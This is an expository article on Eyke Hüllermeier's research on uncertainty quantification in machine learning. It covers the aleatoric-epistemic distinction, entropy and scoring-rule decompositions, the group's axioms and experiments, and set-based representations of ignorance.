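# Eyke Hüllermeier's research on uncertainty in machine learning

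## Why a model should know its limits, and two kinds of uncertainty

Machine learning fits models to data, usually to predict something, such as a diagnosis from test results or a label from a photograph. A fitted model generalises from its training data to new cases, so any of its predictions may be wrong. Researchers in uncertainty quantification study ways to estimate reliably how wrong each prediction may be. Much of this work separates uncertainty that comes from chance (aleatoric) from uncertainty that comes from ignorance (epistemic). Eyke Hüllermeier, a German computer scientist, has argued for that separation in machine learning for more than a decade, and has also criticised the usual ways of measuring the two kinds.

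Hüllermeier heads the Chair of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at LMU Munich and is a principal investigator at the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML). According to LMU Munich's page *Prof. Dr. Eyke Hüllermeier*, he earned his doctorate at Paderborn in 1997 and held chairs at Dortmund, Magdeburg, Marburg and Paderborn before moving to Munich. MCML's *Research Group Eyke Hüllermeier* lists a position paper for the December 2026 NeurIPS conference, which defends the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

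Hüllermeier set out the distinction in a survey with Willem Waegeman of Ghent University, *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*. They posted the first version online in October 2019, when Hüllermeier was still at Paderborn, and the journal *Machine Learning* published it in 2021 (volume 110, pages 457 to 506). Engineers already used the two terms. As far as Hüllermeier and Waegeman know, Robin Senge, Hüllermeier and others were the first to argue for the distinction in machine learning, in a 2014 paper on medical classification, and deep learning researchers took it up a few years later.

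### The case for reporting uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman call a trustworthy representation of uncertainty "a key feature of any machine learning method" because learning derives a general rule from a finite number of observations. Nobody can prove such a rule correct, and any doubt about it carries over to its predictions. This doubt matters most where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medicine. A patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, and the average error rate across all patients is only a limited guide to that.

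Most classifiers already output a percentage that seems to show how certain the label is, but this percentage can be high even when the label is wrong. The survey gives two examples from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled test images. EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, wrongly labelled one photograph "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14% certainty and another "stone wall" with 87.63%.

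Two pictures are weak evidence of overconfidence, since about one in six predictions with an accurate score of 83% should be wrong. Demonstrating overconfidence would require counting the errors over many images with similar scores. But the examples do illustrate that the percentage doesn't distinguish between sources of uncertainty. A score of 83% could come from a picture that anyone would find ambiguous, or from a kind of picture that the training data barely covered. In another of the survey's examples, which is harder to dismiss, changing one word of a negative film review from "this" to "that" made a text classifier label the review positive.

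Hüllermeier described some uses for better uncertainty estimates in a talk in Munich in March 2021, under the heading of trustworthy machine learning. In the slides, also titled *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2021), he asks for systems that quantify their uncertainty, decline to decide when it is high, or return a set of credible answers instead of a single one.

Declining is the easiest of these to define exactly. In a common set-up that Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe, a classifier scores 1 for a correct label, 0 for a wrong one and 1 − c for abstaining, where the user chooses the penalty c. If the favoured label is right with probability p, answering scores p on average, so the classifier should abstain whenever p is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.8. Both EfficientNet predictions are above that, so a system that trusted the percentages would have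 given both wrong answers.

When a system declines to make a prediction, the best next step depends on the source of its uncertainty. If a scan shows a condition that hardly occurred in the training data but that radiologists know well, the case should go to a radiologist. If the scan itself leaves the diagnosis open, a radiologist would face much the same odds as the model, and a different test would help more. The source of uncertainty also matters when choosing which data to collect. In active learning, an algorithm selects the examples for which it requests labels, and it learns very little from labels that are nearly random.

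Some classifiers distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty in their output. They return an empty set of labels where there is too little training data to support any answer, and several labels where there is plenty of data but the classes overlap.

Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probability, often object that an agent that has to choose now should weigh the outcomes by their overall probabilities, regardless of where those probabilities came from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this for forced decisions, but reply that one can often refuse or delay a decision, or first take a step that reduces the uncertainty.

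### Chance and ignorance

The survey's standard example of aleatoric uncertainty is a coin toss. Even the best model of the toss gives only probabilities for heads and tails, and no further information would turn these into a definite answer (Hüllermeier and Waegeman make an exception for Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the exact state of the physical world). Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether the word "kichwa" means head or tail, but they can resolve this uncertainty by looking in a dictionary, where they will find that it means head.

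Aleatoric uncertainty about an outcome comes from chance and would remain even for someone who knew the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, and more information could in principle reduce it. Total uncertainty is all the uncertainty in one prediction, whatever its source.

Most predictions contain both kinds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from Meelis Kull and Peter Flach, who imagine a weather forecaster. She may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may estimate it at 20% from so little data that she could easily be far off. Another month of records is more likely to change the 20% forecast, even though it sounds more informative.

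### Three predictors and the gaps between them

The survey examines the two kinds of uncertainty in supervised learning, the most common setting. The learner receives examples that each pair a description x with an outcome y, such as a patient's measurements and whether the patient turned out to have a certain disease. The usual assumption is that all examples come independently from one fixed but unknown probability distribution. Before training, someone chooses a family of candidate rules, called the hypothesis space or model class, such as all straight-line rules or all neural networks of a given design. A loss function ℓ measures how bad each mistake is.

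Ideally the learner would pick the rule h with the lowest expected loss, which statisticians call its risk. It cannot compute the risk without the unknown distribution, so it makes do with the average loss on the N training examples:

(1/N) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The rule that does best on this average will normally differ from the rule with the lowest risk. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore compare three predictors:

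- the best possible predictor, which for every x gives the answer with the lowest expected loss under the true probabilities;
- the best predictor in the model class, meaning the candidate with the lowest risk;
- the learned predictor, which is whatever training actually produced.

Suppose that 30% of patients with a particular set of measurements have the disease. The best possible predictor gives these patients a 30% probability of disease. If it must choose one label, it chooses "healthy" and is wrong for three in ten of them. No amount of learning from these measurements can remove this uncertainty, which is called aleatoric.

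Suppose next that the model class contains only straight-line rules, while the true relation is curved. The best straight line might put the figure at 40%. Since the true relation is unknown, so is the gap between this figure and the true one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call uncertainty about this gap model uncertainty. Suppose also that the learner has data from only fifty patients, and the line it fits gives 55%. Approximation uncertainty is uncertainty about the gap between this fitted line and the best line in the class. Model and approximation uncertainty together make up epistemic uncertainty, and in this example the two gaps are enough to change the answer from "healthy" to "ill".

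More data reduce approximation uncertainty but not model uncertainty. With unlimited data, a sound learning method finds the best rule in its class, but if the class contains only straight lines, that rule is still a straight line. A richer model class reduces model uncertainty. Deep neural networks can represent so many relations that the best network in the class probably comes close to the best possible predictor, and the survey treats their model uncertainty as negligible. However, their approximation uncertainty is high, especially where data are sparse.

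Most methods ignore model uncertainty by assuming that the model class contains the best possible predictor. They therefore do not account for the risk of model misspecification, where none of the available models matches the true process. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge this and consider it unavoidable to some extent, because learning without any assumptions is impossible. The alternative would be to express uncertainty about which of many candidate classes is the right one, which they do not think is feasible in practice.

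But the assumption has a drawback, as one of the survey's examples shows. A learner has to find a rectangle that encloses the positive examples and leaves out the negative ones. If the sides of the rectangle must be parallel to the axes, the data determine the class of two out of three new points. If the rectangle may also be tilted, the same data leave the class of all three undetermined. A narrow model class therefore lowers the reported uncertainty whether or not the narrowness is justified, and a confident output may depend more on the assumption than on the evidence.

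### Why the split depends on the setting

Epistemic uncertainty is defined as the reducible part, but which part is reducible depends on what can change. The account above allows only more examples of the same kind, with everything else held fixed. In practice people also change what they measure. In an example from the survey, two classes of points overlap along a single feature, so even a perfect model could give only probabilities in the overlap. Adding a second feature separates the classes completely, which shows that the uncertainty came from not knowing that feature rather than from chance.

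Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect the new feature to reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. Aleatoric uncertainty falls only if the feature is relevant. An irrelevant one, such as the patient's shoe size, would probably just make the model harder to fit. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute. Both depend on the setting (the features, the possible outcomes, the model class and the distribution that generates the data), and changing the setting can turn one kind into the other. Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen had reached the same view in 2009, and critics of the distinction have since emphasized this point.

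In his slides, Hüllermeier compares this to the difference between random and pseudo-random numbers. A pseudo-random sequence looks like pure chance but is fully predictable to anyone who knows the formula and the starting value. Similarly, for the user of a medical model, "irreducible" always means "irreducible given these measurements". With an additional blood test, the 30% in the example above might split into patients near 0% and patients near 100%.

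The setting can also change unintentionally. We can estimate a coin's bias from a run of tosses, and how precise that estimate is, but only if the coin stays the same and heads and tails remain the only outcomes. Real classification problems break both conditions, because old classes disappear and new ones emerge. An out-of-distribution input, which is of a kind that did not occur in the training data, may not belong to any class the model was trained on. Hüllermeier and Waegeman admit that if such surprises are possible, both making a prediction and assessing its uncertainty become difficult.

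### Second-order distributions and ensembles

An ordinary neural network outputs a probability for each class but does not indicate how certain those probabilities are. In the survey's terms, it captures aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty. To represent both, many methods use a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions that expresses uncertainty about the predicted probabilities.

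Let θ be the coin's chance of landing heads. A person who knows that the coin is fair puts all the probability on θ = 1/2, while a person who knows nothing about the coin might spread the probability evenly over every value from 0 to 1. A Bayesian predicts the next toss by averaging over θ. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that this average is 1/2 for both people, so the prediction doesn't reflect the difference in what they know.

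The difference between the two people returns if they can watch one toss before they bet. Suppose it lands heads. For the person who knows the coin is fair, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 1/2. For the other person, it is now the average of θ² divided by the average of θ, which is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, so only this person gains from watching. This seems to be the best way to understand the survey's reply to the Bayesian objection, but it also limits the reply, because the calculation is itself Bayesian. The complaint applies to a system that passes on the averaged 1/2 and discards the rest, not to Bayesian reasoning as such.

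In Bayesian learning, the learner gives every candidate rule a prior weight and multiplies it by the probability of the data under that rule. The resulting weights give the second-order distribution, and the more they concentrate on a few similar rules, the lower the epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for large neural networks, so practitioners approximate it. One popular method is to train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed ensembles of neural networks in 2017 as a simple alternative to Bayesian neural networks. If five networks all give a probability of 0.5, they agree that both outcomes are equally likely. If they give 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the spread shows that the networks have not learned enough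 to settle the case.

Agreement among the members of an ensemble is harder to interpret than disagreement, because the members usually share a design and a training set and can also share a mistake. Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat uncertainty about a network's weights as a special case of approximation uncertainty, so even a perfect account of that uncertainty would leave out the possibility that the whole model class is wrong.

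## Measuring uncertainty with entropy, and the group's doubts about it

Disagreement within an ensemble is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, but ranking inputs by their uncertainty requires a number for each one. Researchers usually compute this number using entropy, a measure Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 in his theory of communication. Hüllermeier and several colleagues have criticised this method and proposed alternatives.

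### Splitting entropy into two parts

If a prediction gives class k the probability pₖ, its entropy is

H(p) = −Σ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

Entropy is measured here in bits. With two classes, it ranges from 0, when one class is certain, to 1, when both have a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 give an entropy of 0.72.

An ensemble of M models produces M predictions p¹, …, pᴹ with the average p̄. The standard decomposition is

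H(p̄) = (1/M) · Σ H(pᵐ) + I

The left-hand side is the entropy of the averaged prediction and stands for total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions and stands for aleatoric uncertainty, since a single prediction reflects only chance. The remainder, I, is the mutual information and stands for epistemic uncertainty. It is the average number of bits by which uncertainty about the outcome would fall if we learned which model was right.

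Suppose two models give a patient disease probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5, so total uncertainty is 1.00 bits. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.72 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.28 is epistemic. If both models predict 0.5, the total is again 1.00, but all of it is aleatoric.

The exact formula averages over the whole second-order distribution. An ensemble approximates these averages by treating its members as random samples from that distribution. Training large networks takes a lot of computation, so many ensembles have only five to ten members and can easily miss predictions that are possible but unlikely.

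Neil Houlsby and colleagues proposed the decomposition in 2011 for active learning, and Stefan Depeweg and colleagues helped establish it in deep learning in 2018. *probly* (2026), a paper on software for uncertainty-aware machine learning, still describes it as standard practice, while noting the criticism.

### The 2023 critique

Much of that criticism goes back to Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, which appeared at the UAI conference in 2023. Paul Hofman, Bernd Bischl and Hüllermeier were the other authors. They do not dispute the mathematics of the decomposition, only whether its terms measure what researchers take them to measure. To test this, they list six properties, or axioms, that good measures should have:

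- A0: no uncertainty is ever negative.
- A1: epistemic uncertainty is zero when the learner is sure of the true probabilities.
- A2: epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when the second-order distribution is uniform, so that all possible values of the probabilities are equally likely.
- A3: epistemic and total uncertainty do not fall when the second-order distribution spreads out around the same mean. In the strict version, they rise.
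- A4: aleatoric and total uncertainty do not fall when the distribution moves towards even odds without changing its shape. In the strict version, they rise.
- A5: epistemic uncertainty stays the same when the distribution moves without changing its shape.

Their main example is a learner that knows nothing about the chance θ of a positive outcome and therefore has a uniform second-order distribution. The decomposition gives 0.28 bits of epistemic and 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, although one would expect nearly all the uncertainty to be epistemic. The figures are the same, to two decimals, for the two models that predict 0.2 and 0.8.

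Now suppose the learner gives equal probability to "certainly yes" (θ = 1) and "certainly no" (θ = 0). Epistemic uncertainty is 1.00, the highest possible value. Yet this distribution excludes every value of θ in between, so it reflects more knowledge than one that excludes nothing. Total uncertainty is 1.00 for both distributions because it depends only on the averaged prediction, so it violates the strict version of A3.

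Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. But the scores make sense if epistemic uncertainty means how much finding out the truth would reduce the learner's uncertainty about the outcome. If a coin is known to have either two heads or two tails, one look at it is enough to predict every toss, whereas learning the exact bias of an ordinary bent coin usually still leaves the next toss uncertain. On this reading, a score of 0.28 means that most of the uncertainty about the outcome would remain even if the learner knew θ.

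### A conflict between two axioms

The even split also shows that no measure can satisfy both A2 and the strict version of A3. Replacing each value θ in the uniform distribution by 1 with probability θ, and by 0 otherwise, produces an even split between 0 and 1. The replacements for each θ average to θ, so this spreads the distribution out without moving its mean. The strict version of A3 therefore requires the even split to have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform distribution, but A2 allows no distribution to have more than the uniform one. A measure can satisfy both A2 and the weak version of A3 only by giving the two distributions the same score.

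So the complaint that the even split scores higher than complete ignorance depends on A2, which anyone who accepts the strict version of A3 has to reject.

The paper's Proposition 4, that mutual information violates A3, does not hold as printed. Spreading the distribution around its mean leaves the averaged prediction unchanged, and therefore the total uncertainty too. It can only lower the average entropy of the single predictions, because entropy is a concave function (its graph bends downwards everywhere). Mutual information is the total uncertainty minus this average, so it cannot fall. Wimmer and colleagues' example moves from an even split between 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform distribution. This changes the mean from 0.70 to 0.50, so it isn't a spread around the same mean, and mutual information rises anyway, from about 0.24 to 0.28.

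Their objection based on A5 holds, but their example shows a smaller effect than they report. They compare a uniform distribution on the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 with one on the interval from 0.45 to 0.85, and report epistemic uncertainties of 0.04 and 0.08. Direct integration gives about 0.039 and 0.043. The effect is larger near 0 and 1 because entropy changes faster there. For example, the interval from 0 to 0.4 gives about 0.068.

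Later papers have only partly dealt with the conflict. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) kept both axioms and added two more, but called A2 "not without controversy". They also state that mutual information, when computed for each class and summed, satisfies the strict version of A3. With two classes, this sum is twice the ordinary mutual information, so their theorem contradicts the earlier Proposition 4. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which tests a newer measure, still lists both A2 and the strict version of A3.

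### Can the two kinds be added up?

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. They argue that before a learner has seen any data, ideal measures of epistemic and total uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, say from 0 to 1, then both equal 1, and the aleatoric part must be 0 for the sum to hold. But the outcome may well be random, in which case the true aleatoric uncertainty is positive. At best, the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty would be a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

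The argument is valid, but it assumes that the two maxima coincide. The entropy decomposition avoids the problem by giving the ignorant learner an epistemic score of only 0.28, which is what the critics object to. Its aleatoric term is an average over everything the learner still considers possible. For the ignorant learner, the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, and 0.72 is the average.

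Sale and colleagues later defended treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They define total uncertainty as the lowest expected loss a learner can achieve, and aleatoric uncertainty as the expected loss that would remain if the learner were given the true probabilities before predicting. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, so the parts add up by definition.

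### What the experiments found

In the 2023 paper, Wimmer and colleagues also tested the decomposition on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). They used either an ensemble of ten networks or the Laplace approximation, which draws ten predictions from a distribution around a single trained network. They ran each experiment three times and scaled the scores to between 0 and 1.

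In the first experiment, they increased the training data from 1% to 100% of the available images. They expected the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty to rise toward its true value. In three of the four combinations of method and dataset, the estimate started high and fell. For the CIFAR10 ensemble it dropped from 0.71 to 0.05, although the images were no less ambiguous. An engineer who trusted the initial 0.71 might have decided that more data would not help. The exception was the Laplace approximation on MNIST, where nearly all the uncertainty was epistemic at first, as expected.

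Next, they reduced the images' resolution to make them harder to recognise. With MNIST images of only 3 × 3 pixels, the ensemble's aleatoric score rose from 0.005 to 0.53, but its epistemic score rose only from 0.003 to 0.012. Wimmer and colleagues had expected a clearer rise, since noisy data make the boundaries between classes harder to learn. This result is weaker evidence against the measure, because a network trained on tens of thousands of images may learn quite accurately how often each blurred pattern is a 3 or an 8, in which case low epistemic uncertainty is correct.

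The results also depended heavily on the choice of method. When the researchers trained networks on rectangles and then showed them other polygons, the Laplace approximation gave about five times as much total uncertainty as the ensemble. Some of the odd results may therefore come from the networks rather than the formula. These tests show that the standard split can mislead, but they were small and used models of the time, so they don't show how often this happens in current systems.

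### Measures from any proper scoring rule

The group responded by replacing entropy with a family of measures. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) builds a measure from any proper scoring rule, a loss for probability forecasts that is lowest in expectation when the forecast matches the true probabilities. Kotelevskii and Panov independently developed the same idea for second-order distributions, while Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier also applied it to sets of probability distributions.

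Let L(q, θ) be the expected loss from predicting q when the true probabilities are θ, and let θ̄ be the averaged prediction. The three measures are averages over the second-order distribution:

- total uncertainty is the average of L(θ̄, θ);
- aleatoric uncertainty is the average of L(θ, θ);
- epistemic uncertainty is the difference between them.

This is the entropy decomposition again when the loss is logarithmic, meaning −log₂ of the probability given to the actual outcome. Squared error, or the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Zero-one loss depends only on whether the most probable class was right. The table shows each total as the sum of its aleatoric and epistemic parts.

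| Loss | Models predict 0.2 and 0.8 | Models predict 0.6 and 0.9 | Uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.00 = 0.72 + 0.28 | 0.81 = 0.72 + 0.09 | 1.00 = 0.72 + 0.28 |
| Squared error | 0.50 = 0.32 + 0.18 | 0.375 = 0.330 + 0.045 | 0.50 = 0.33 + 0.17 |
| Zero-one | 0.50 = 0.20 + 0.30 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 | 0.50 = 0.25 + 0.25 |

If one model gives a class a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.9, both favour that class. Learning which model is right would not change the decision, so the epistemic uncertainty under zero-one loss is 0. The models still disagree about the probability, which matters to anyone who has to weigh the risk of being wrong.

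The new family does not satisfy all the axioms either. Squared error satisfies A5, which entropy does not. But the uniform distribution still has much lower epistemic uncertainty than the even split between "certainly yes" and "certainly no", which scores 0.50 under both squared error and zero-one loss. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) explain why in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. They prove that if the true probabilities are the only forecast with the lowest expected loss, as with logarithmic loss and squared error, epistemic uncertainty cannot fall when a distribution spreads out around its mean. The family therefore satisfies A3 for epistemic uncertainty but not A2.

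Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), who are outside the group, go further in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*. They argue that uncertainty measures need no axioms because they follow from the choice of loss and from how people will use the model. If a hospital plans to deploy one of the two models that predict 0.2 and 0.8, but doesn't yet know which, the 0.28 bits of disagreement are epistemic. If it plans to use their average as a single model, all 1.00 bits count as aleatoric.

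### Which measure for which task

Hofman and colleagues compare the three losses on three tasks in a 2025 paper subtitled "One Size Does Not Fit All", which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. They recommend choosing the measure to fit the task.

The first task is selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer on the inputs where it is most uncertain. Hofman and colleagues prove that it is best to reject the inputs with the highest expected loss first. Total uncertainty, computed with the same loss that the user cares about, is the model's estimate of that expected loss. They tested the result with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that predicts types of forest cover from map data, and averaged the loss on the remaining inputs over all rejection rates.

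When the loss was the share of wrong labels, the zero-one measure did best, with an average of 0.204 against 0.217 for squared error and 0.234 for entropy. In the other comparisons, matching the measure to the loss made little difference. For example, with logarithmic loss, entropy scored 0.916 and squared error 0.915. The theorem assumes that the learner's second-order distribution is accurate, which may be why the gains are smaller in practice. Rejecting inputs by mutual information alone gave a higher error, 0.276, so rejection tests are a poor way to judge measures of epistemic uncertainty, although researchers often use them for that.

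Mutual information did best at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Hofman and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR10, then tested it on a mix of CIFAR10 images and photographs of house numbers. They measured how often a randomly chosen unfamiliar image had higher epistemic uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. This happened 87.2% of the time with mutual information, 86.8% with squared error and 77.6% with zero-one loss. Mutual information came first in all 23 reported combinations of data and method, sometimes by a fraction of a percentage point. They warn that the ranking may depend on how the unfamiliar images differ from the familiar ones.

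In active learning, the zero-one measure of epistemic uncertainty needed the fewest labels to reach a given accuracy. In the MNIST experiment, the network started with 100 labelled images and requested 100 more in each of 50 rounds. The measure selects images for which plausible models predict different classes, because their labels are the most likely to change a decision. The paper shows the advantage only as learning curves, so its size is hard to state.

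These results weaken the case for abandoning mutual information. The group criticised it in 2023, but it was the best of the three measures for recognising unfamiliar inputs, which is one of the main uses of epistemic uncertainty.

### Single classes and numerical outcomes

All the measures so far give one score for a whole prediction, but a doctor may need to know which diagnosis is in doubt. Sale and colleagues therefore treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and split its variance into the average of θ(1 − θ), the aleatoric part, and the variance of θ, the epistemic part. Summed over all classes, these parts equal the squared-error measures. In one cancer scan from their tests, both kinds of uncertainty were low for melanoma and high for lung cancer and lymphoma, so an expert could focus on labelling more images of those two. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for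 Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) points out that entropy also ignores any order among the classes, so doubt between neighbouring stages of a disease gets the same score as doubt between the first and the last.

Regression, where the outcome is a number, needs different axioms. Bülte, Sale and colleagues proposed a set in *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (2025), and the paper's final version appeared at UAI in August 2026. In the 2025 version, they assign the highest epistemic uncertainty to distributions with infinite variance, because no uniform distribution exists over an unlimited range.

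Neither of the usual measures, entropy and variance, satisfies all of these axioms. Entropy can be negative for numerical outcomes, and its value depends on the unit. A bell-shaped forecast with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has an entropy of about −1.3 bits, while the same forecast in centimetres has an entropy of about 5.4 bits. Variance is never negative, but its epistemic part measures only disagreement about the mean. If two models both forecast a mean of 20 degrees, one with a standard deviation of 1 degree and the other with 5, the epistemic part of the variance is zero.

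*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) proposes measures that satisfy an adapted version of the axioms, though they satisfy one axiom only in its weak form. Hüllermeier's group has extended its scoring-rule approach to regression. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026) describe a family of measures that users can adjust, for example to make them more sensitive to extreme outcomes.

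## Representing ignorance with sets of probabilities

Hüllermeier and Waegeman question the use of probabilities as the starting point for all the measures in the previous section, because probability distributions are not well suited to expressing a lack of knowledge. Averaging over a coin's possible biases hides the difference between a coin known to be fair and one about which nothing is known. A second-order distribution preserves this difference, but someone still has to choose a distribution to represent complete ignorance.

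The uniform distribution is the usual choice for representing ignorance, but the survey uses the example of a cube to show that the resulting probabilities depend on which quantity is assumed to be uniform. Suppose we know only that a cube's side is between 1 and 2 cm. A uniform distribution over the side gives a probability of 0.5 that it is shorter than 1.5 cm, and therefore that the volume is below 3.375 cm³. A uniform distribution over the volume, which lies between 1 and 8 cm³, gives the same event a probability of only 0.34. The two distributions are meant to represent the same ignorance, yet they give different probabilities. Statisticians have developed "non-informative" priors in response, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman still consider the uniform prior debatable as a representation of ignorance.

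A set avoids the problem, because "between 1 and 2 cm" translates exactly into "between 1 and 8 cm³", with no claim about which values are more likely. A set can also easily express less knowledge by including more candidates, whereas probabilities have to sum to 1, so making one candidate more probable makes others less so.

### Why a network cannot simply learn to report its ignorance

Several groups have tried to avoid both priors and ensembles by training one network to output a second-order distribution. The network learns by minimising a loss on labelled examples, as ordinary networks do. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that networks trained with the losses proposed for this purpose do not represent their epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

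They require that, as observations accumulate, the uncertainty in the distribution with the lowest loss should on average never rise, and should fall at some point. They also require that, with unlimited data, this distribution should concentrate entirely on the true probabilities.

The simplest proposal is to take an ordinary loss and average it over the second-order distribution. For a coin with chance θ of heads, let the loss be (θ − y)², where y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If a share f of the tosses landed heads, the average loss of a second-order distribution with mean m and variance v is

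f(1 − f) + (m − f)² + v

Any spread adds to the loss, so the network minimizes its loss by putting all the probability on θ = f. After one head and one tail, this means assigning probability 1 to the coin being fair, just as it would after a million evenly split tosses. Bengs and colleagues prove that the same happens with every loss for which the loss of the averaged prediction is no greater than the average loss of the individual predictions, including squared error and logarithmic loss.

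Other proposals add a penalty, weighted by a number λ, for moving away from the uniform distribution. The best output is still complete certainty if λ is too small, and the output never concentrates on the truth if λ is too large. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that the two theorems behind these results may leave a range of λ in between where neither applies. The underlying problem is that the penalty applies to every training example, so more data do not outweigh it, whereas a Bayesian prior counts only once.

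Their simulations show how strongly the result depends on λ. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the entropy of the best second-order distribution was 3.4 bits with λ = 0.1 and 6.5 bits with λ = 10, compared with about 10 bits for the uniform distribution. However, the reported entropies also fall steadily with more tosses, which would not happen under the loss used in the theorems. They match a penalty applied once to the whole data set. For example, direct calculation on that assumption gives 8.19 bits for 1,000 tosses and λ = 10, which is the reported figure. The simulations therefore support the point about λ but not the one about convergence.

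The first paper left open whether some other loss might work. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, considered any loss that compares a second-order distribution with an observed outcome. The core of the difficulty fits in one line. If a learner's belief has mean m and it reports the distribution R, it expects a loss of

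m · L(R, heads) + (1 − m) · L(R, tails)

The only feature of the belief that affects the expected loss here is its mean, m. The person who knows that the coin is fair and the person who knows nothing both have m = 1/2, so they expect the same loss from every possible report. Therefore, no loss function can make honesty the only best strategy for both of them.

The theorem in the January 2023 preprint goes further than this and is too strong as printed. According to the theorem, honesty cannot be even one of several best strategies under the first set of conditions. The squared error of the averaged prediction is a counterexample, because it meets those conditions and an honest report minimises it. Every other report with the same mean also minimises it, so the practical conclusion still holds.

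Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, which contain only outcomes. Learning a distribution over probabilities from examples would require observed probabilities. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which influences the answer. Their result does not apply to ensembles or to ordinary Bayesian learning, where the second-order distribution does not come from minimising a loss of this kind.

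### Plausibility instead of probability

In their 2014 paper on medical classification, Senge, Hüllermeier and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't use a prior. It gives every model and every outcome a plausibility between 0 (ruled out) and 1 (fully plausible). Plausibilities need not add up to 1, so two outcomes can both be fully plausible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the method for two classes.

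A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data. Its plausibility, also called the normalised or relative likelihood, is its likelihood divided by that of the best-fitting model. The best-fitting model therefore has a plausibility of 1.

Each model also supports one of the two classes. If it gives heads a probability of θ, its support for heads is 2θ − 1, or 0 if θ is below 1/2. Support for tails is defined in the same way, as 1 − 2θ or 0. Heads is then plausible to the extent that some model is both plausible itself and strongly in favour of heads:

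plausibility of heads = max over all models of min(plausibility of the model, its support for heads)

Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two class plausibilities, which is the degree to which both classes are plausible. Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the larger plausibility, which is the degree to which neither class is plausible.

For a coin, the models are all values of θ, the probability of heads, from 0 to 1. After 5 heads in 10 tosses, the plausibility of heads is determined by θ = 0.70, because higher values fit the data worse and lower values support heads less. This value is 0.41 times as likely as the best-fitting value of 0.5, and its support for heads is also 0.41.

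| Data | Plausibility of heads | Plausibility of tails | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 heads in 10 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 50 heads in 100 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 8 heads in 10 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Mutual information gives a completely ignorant learner only 0.28 bits, whereas this measure starts at its maximum and falls as evidence accumulates. The aleatoric score of 0 before the first toss is only a lower bound, so the coin may still be unpredictable. The bound rises as the tosses provide evidence that the outcomes are random.

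The last row shows that the measure captures uncertainty about which side is more likely, which is narrower than uncertainty about θ. Ten tosses leave θ rather uncertain in either case, but 8 heads in 10 make it fairly clear that heads is more likely, so the epistemic score is only 0.08. The measure therefore suits a user who has to pick a class much better than one who needs the probability itself.

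For complex models, finding the maximum can be a hard optimisation problem. Because the plausibilities are relative, the best model in the class also gets a plausibility of 1 even when every model fits badly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman suggest allowing the highest plausibility to fall below 1 and treating any gap as a sign of model misspecification.

### Credal sets and how to measure them

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the learner regards as possible. It is usually convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. For a coin toss, it might contain every distribution with a probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.9. The width of this interval reflects how little the learner knows about the coin's bias, while each value within it describes the randomness of the toss.

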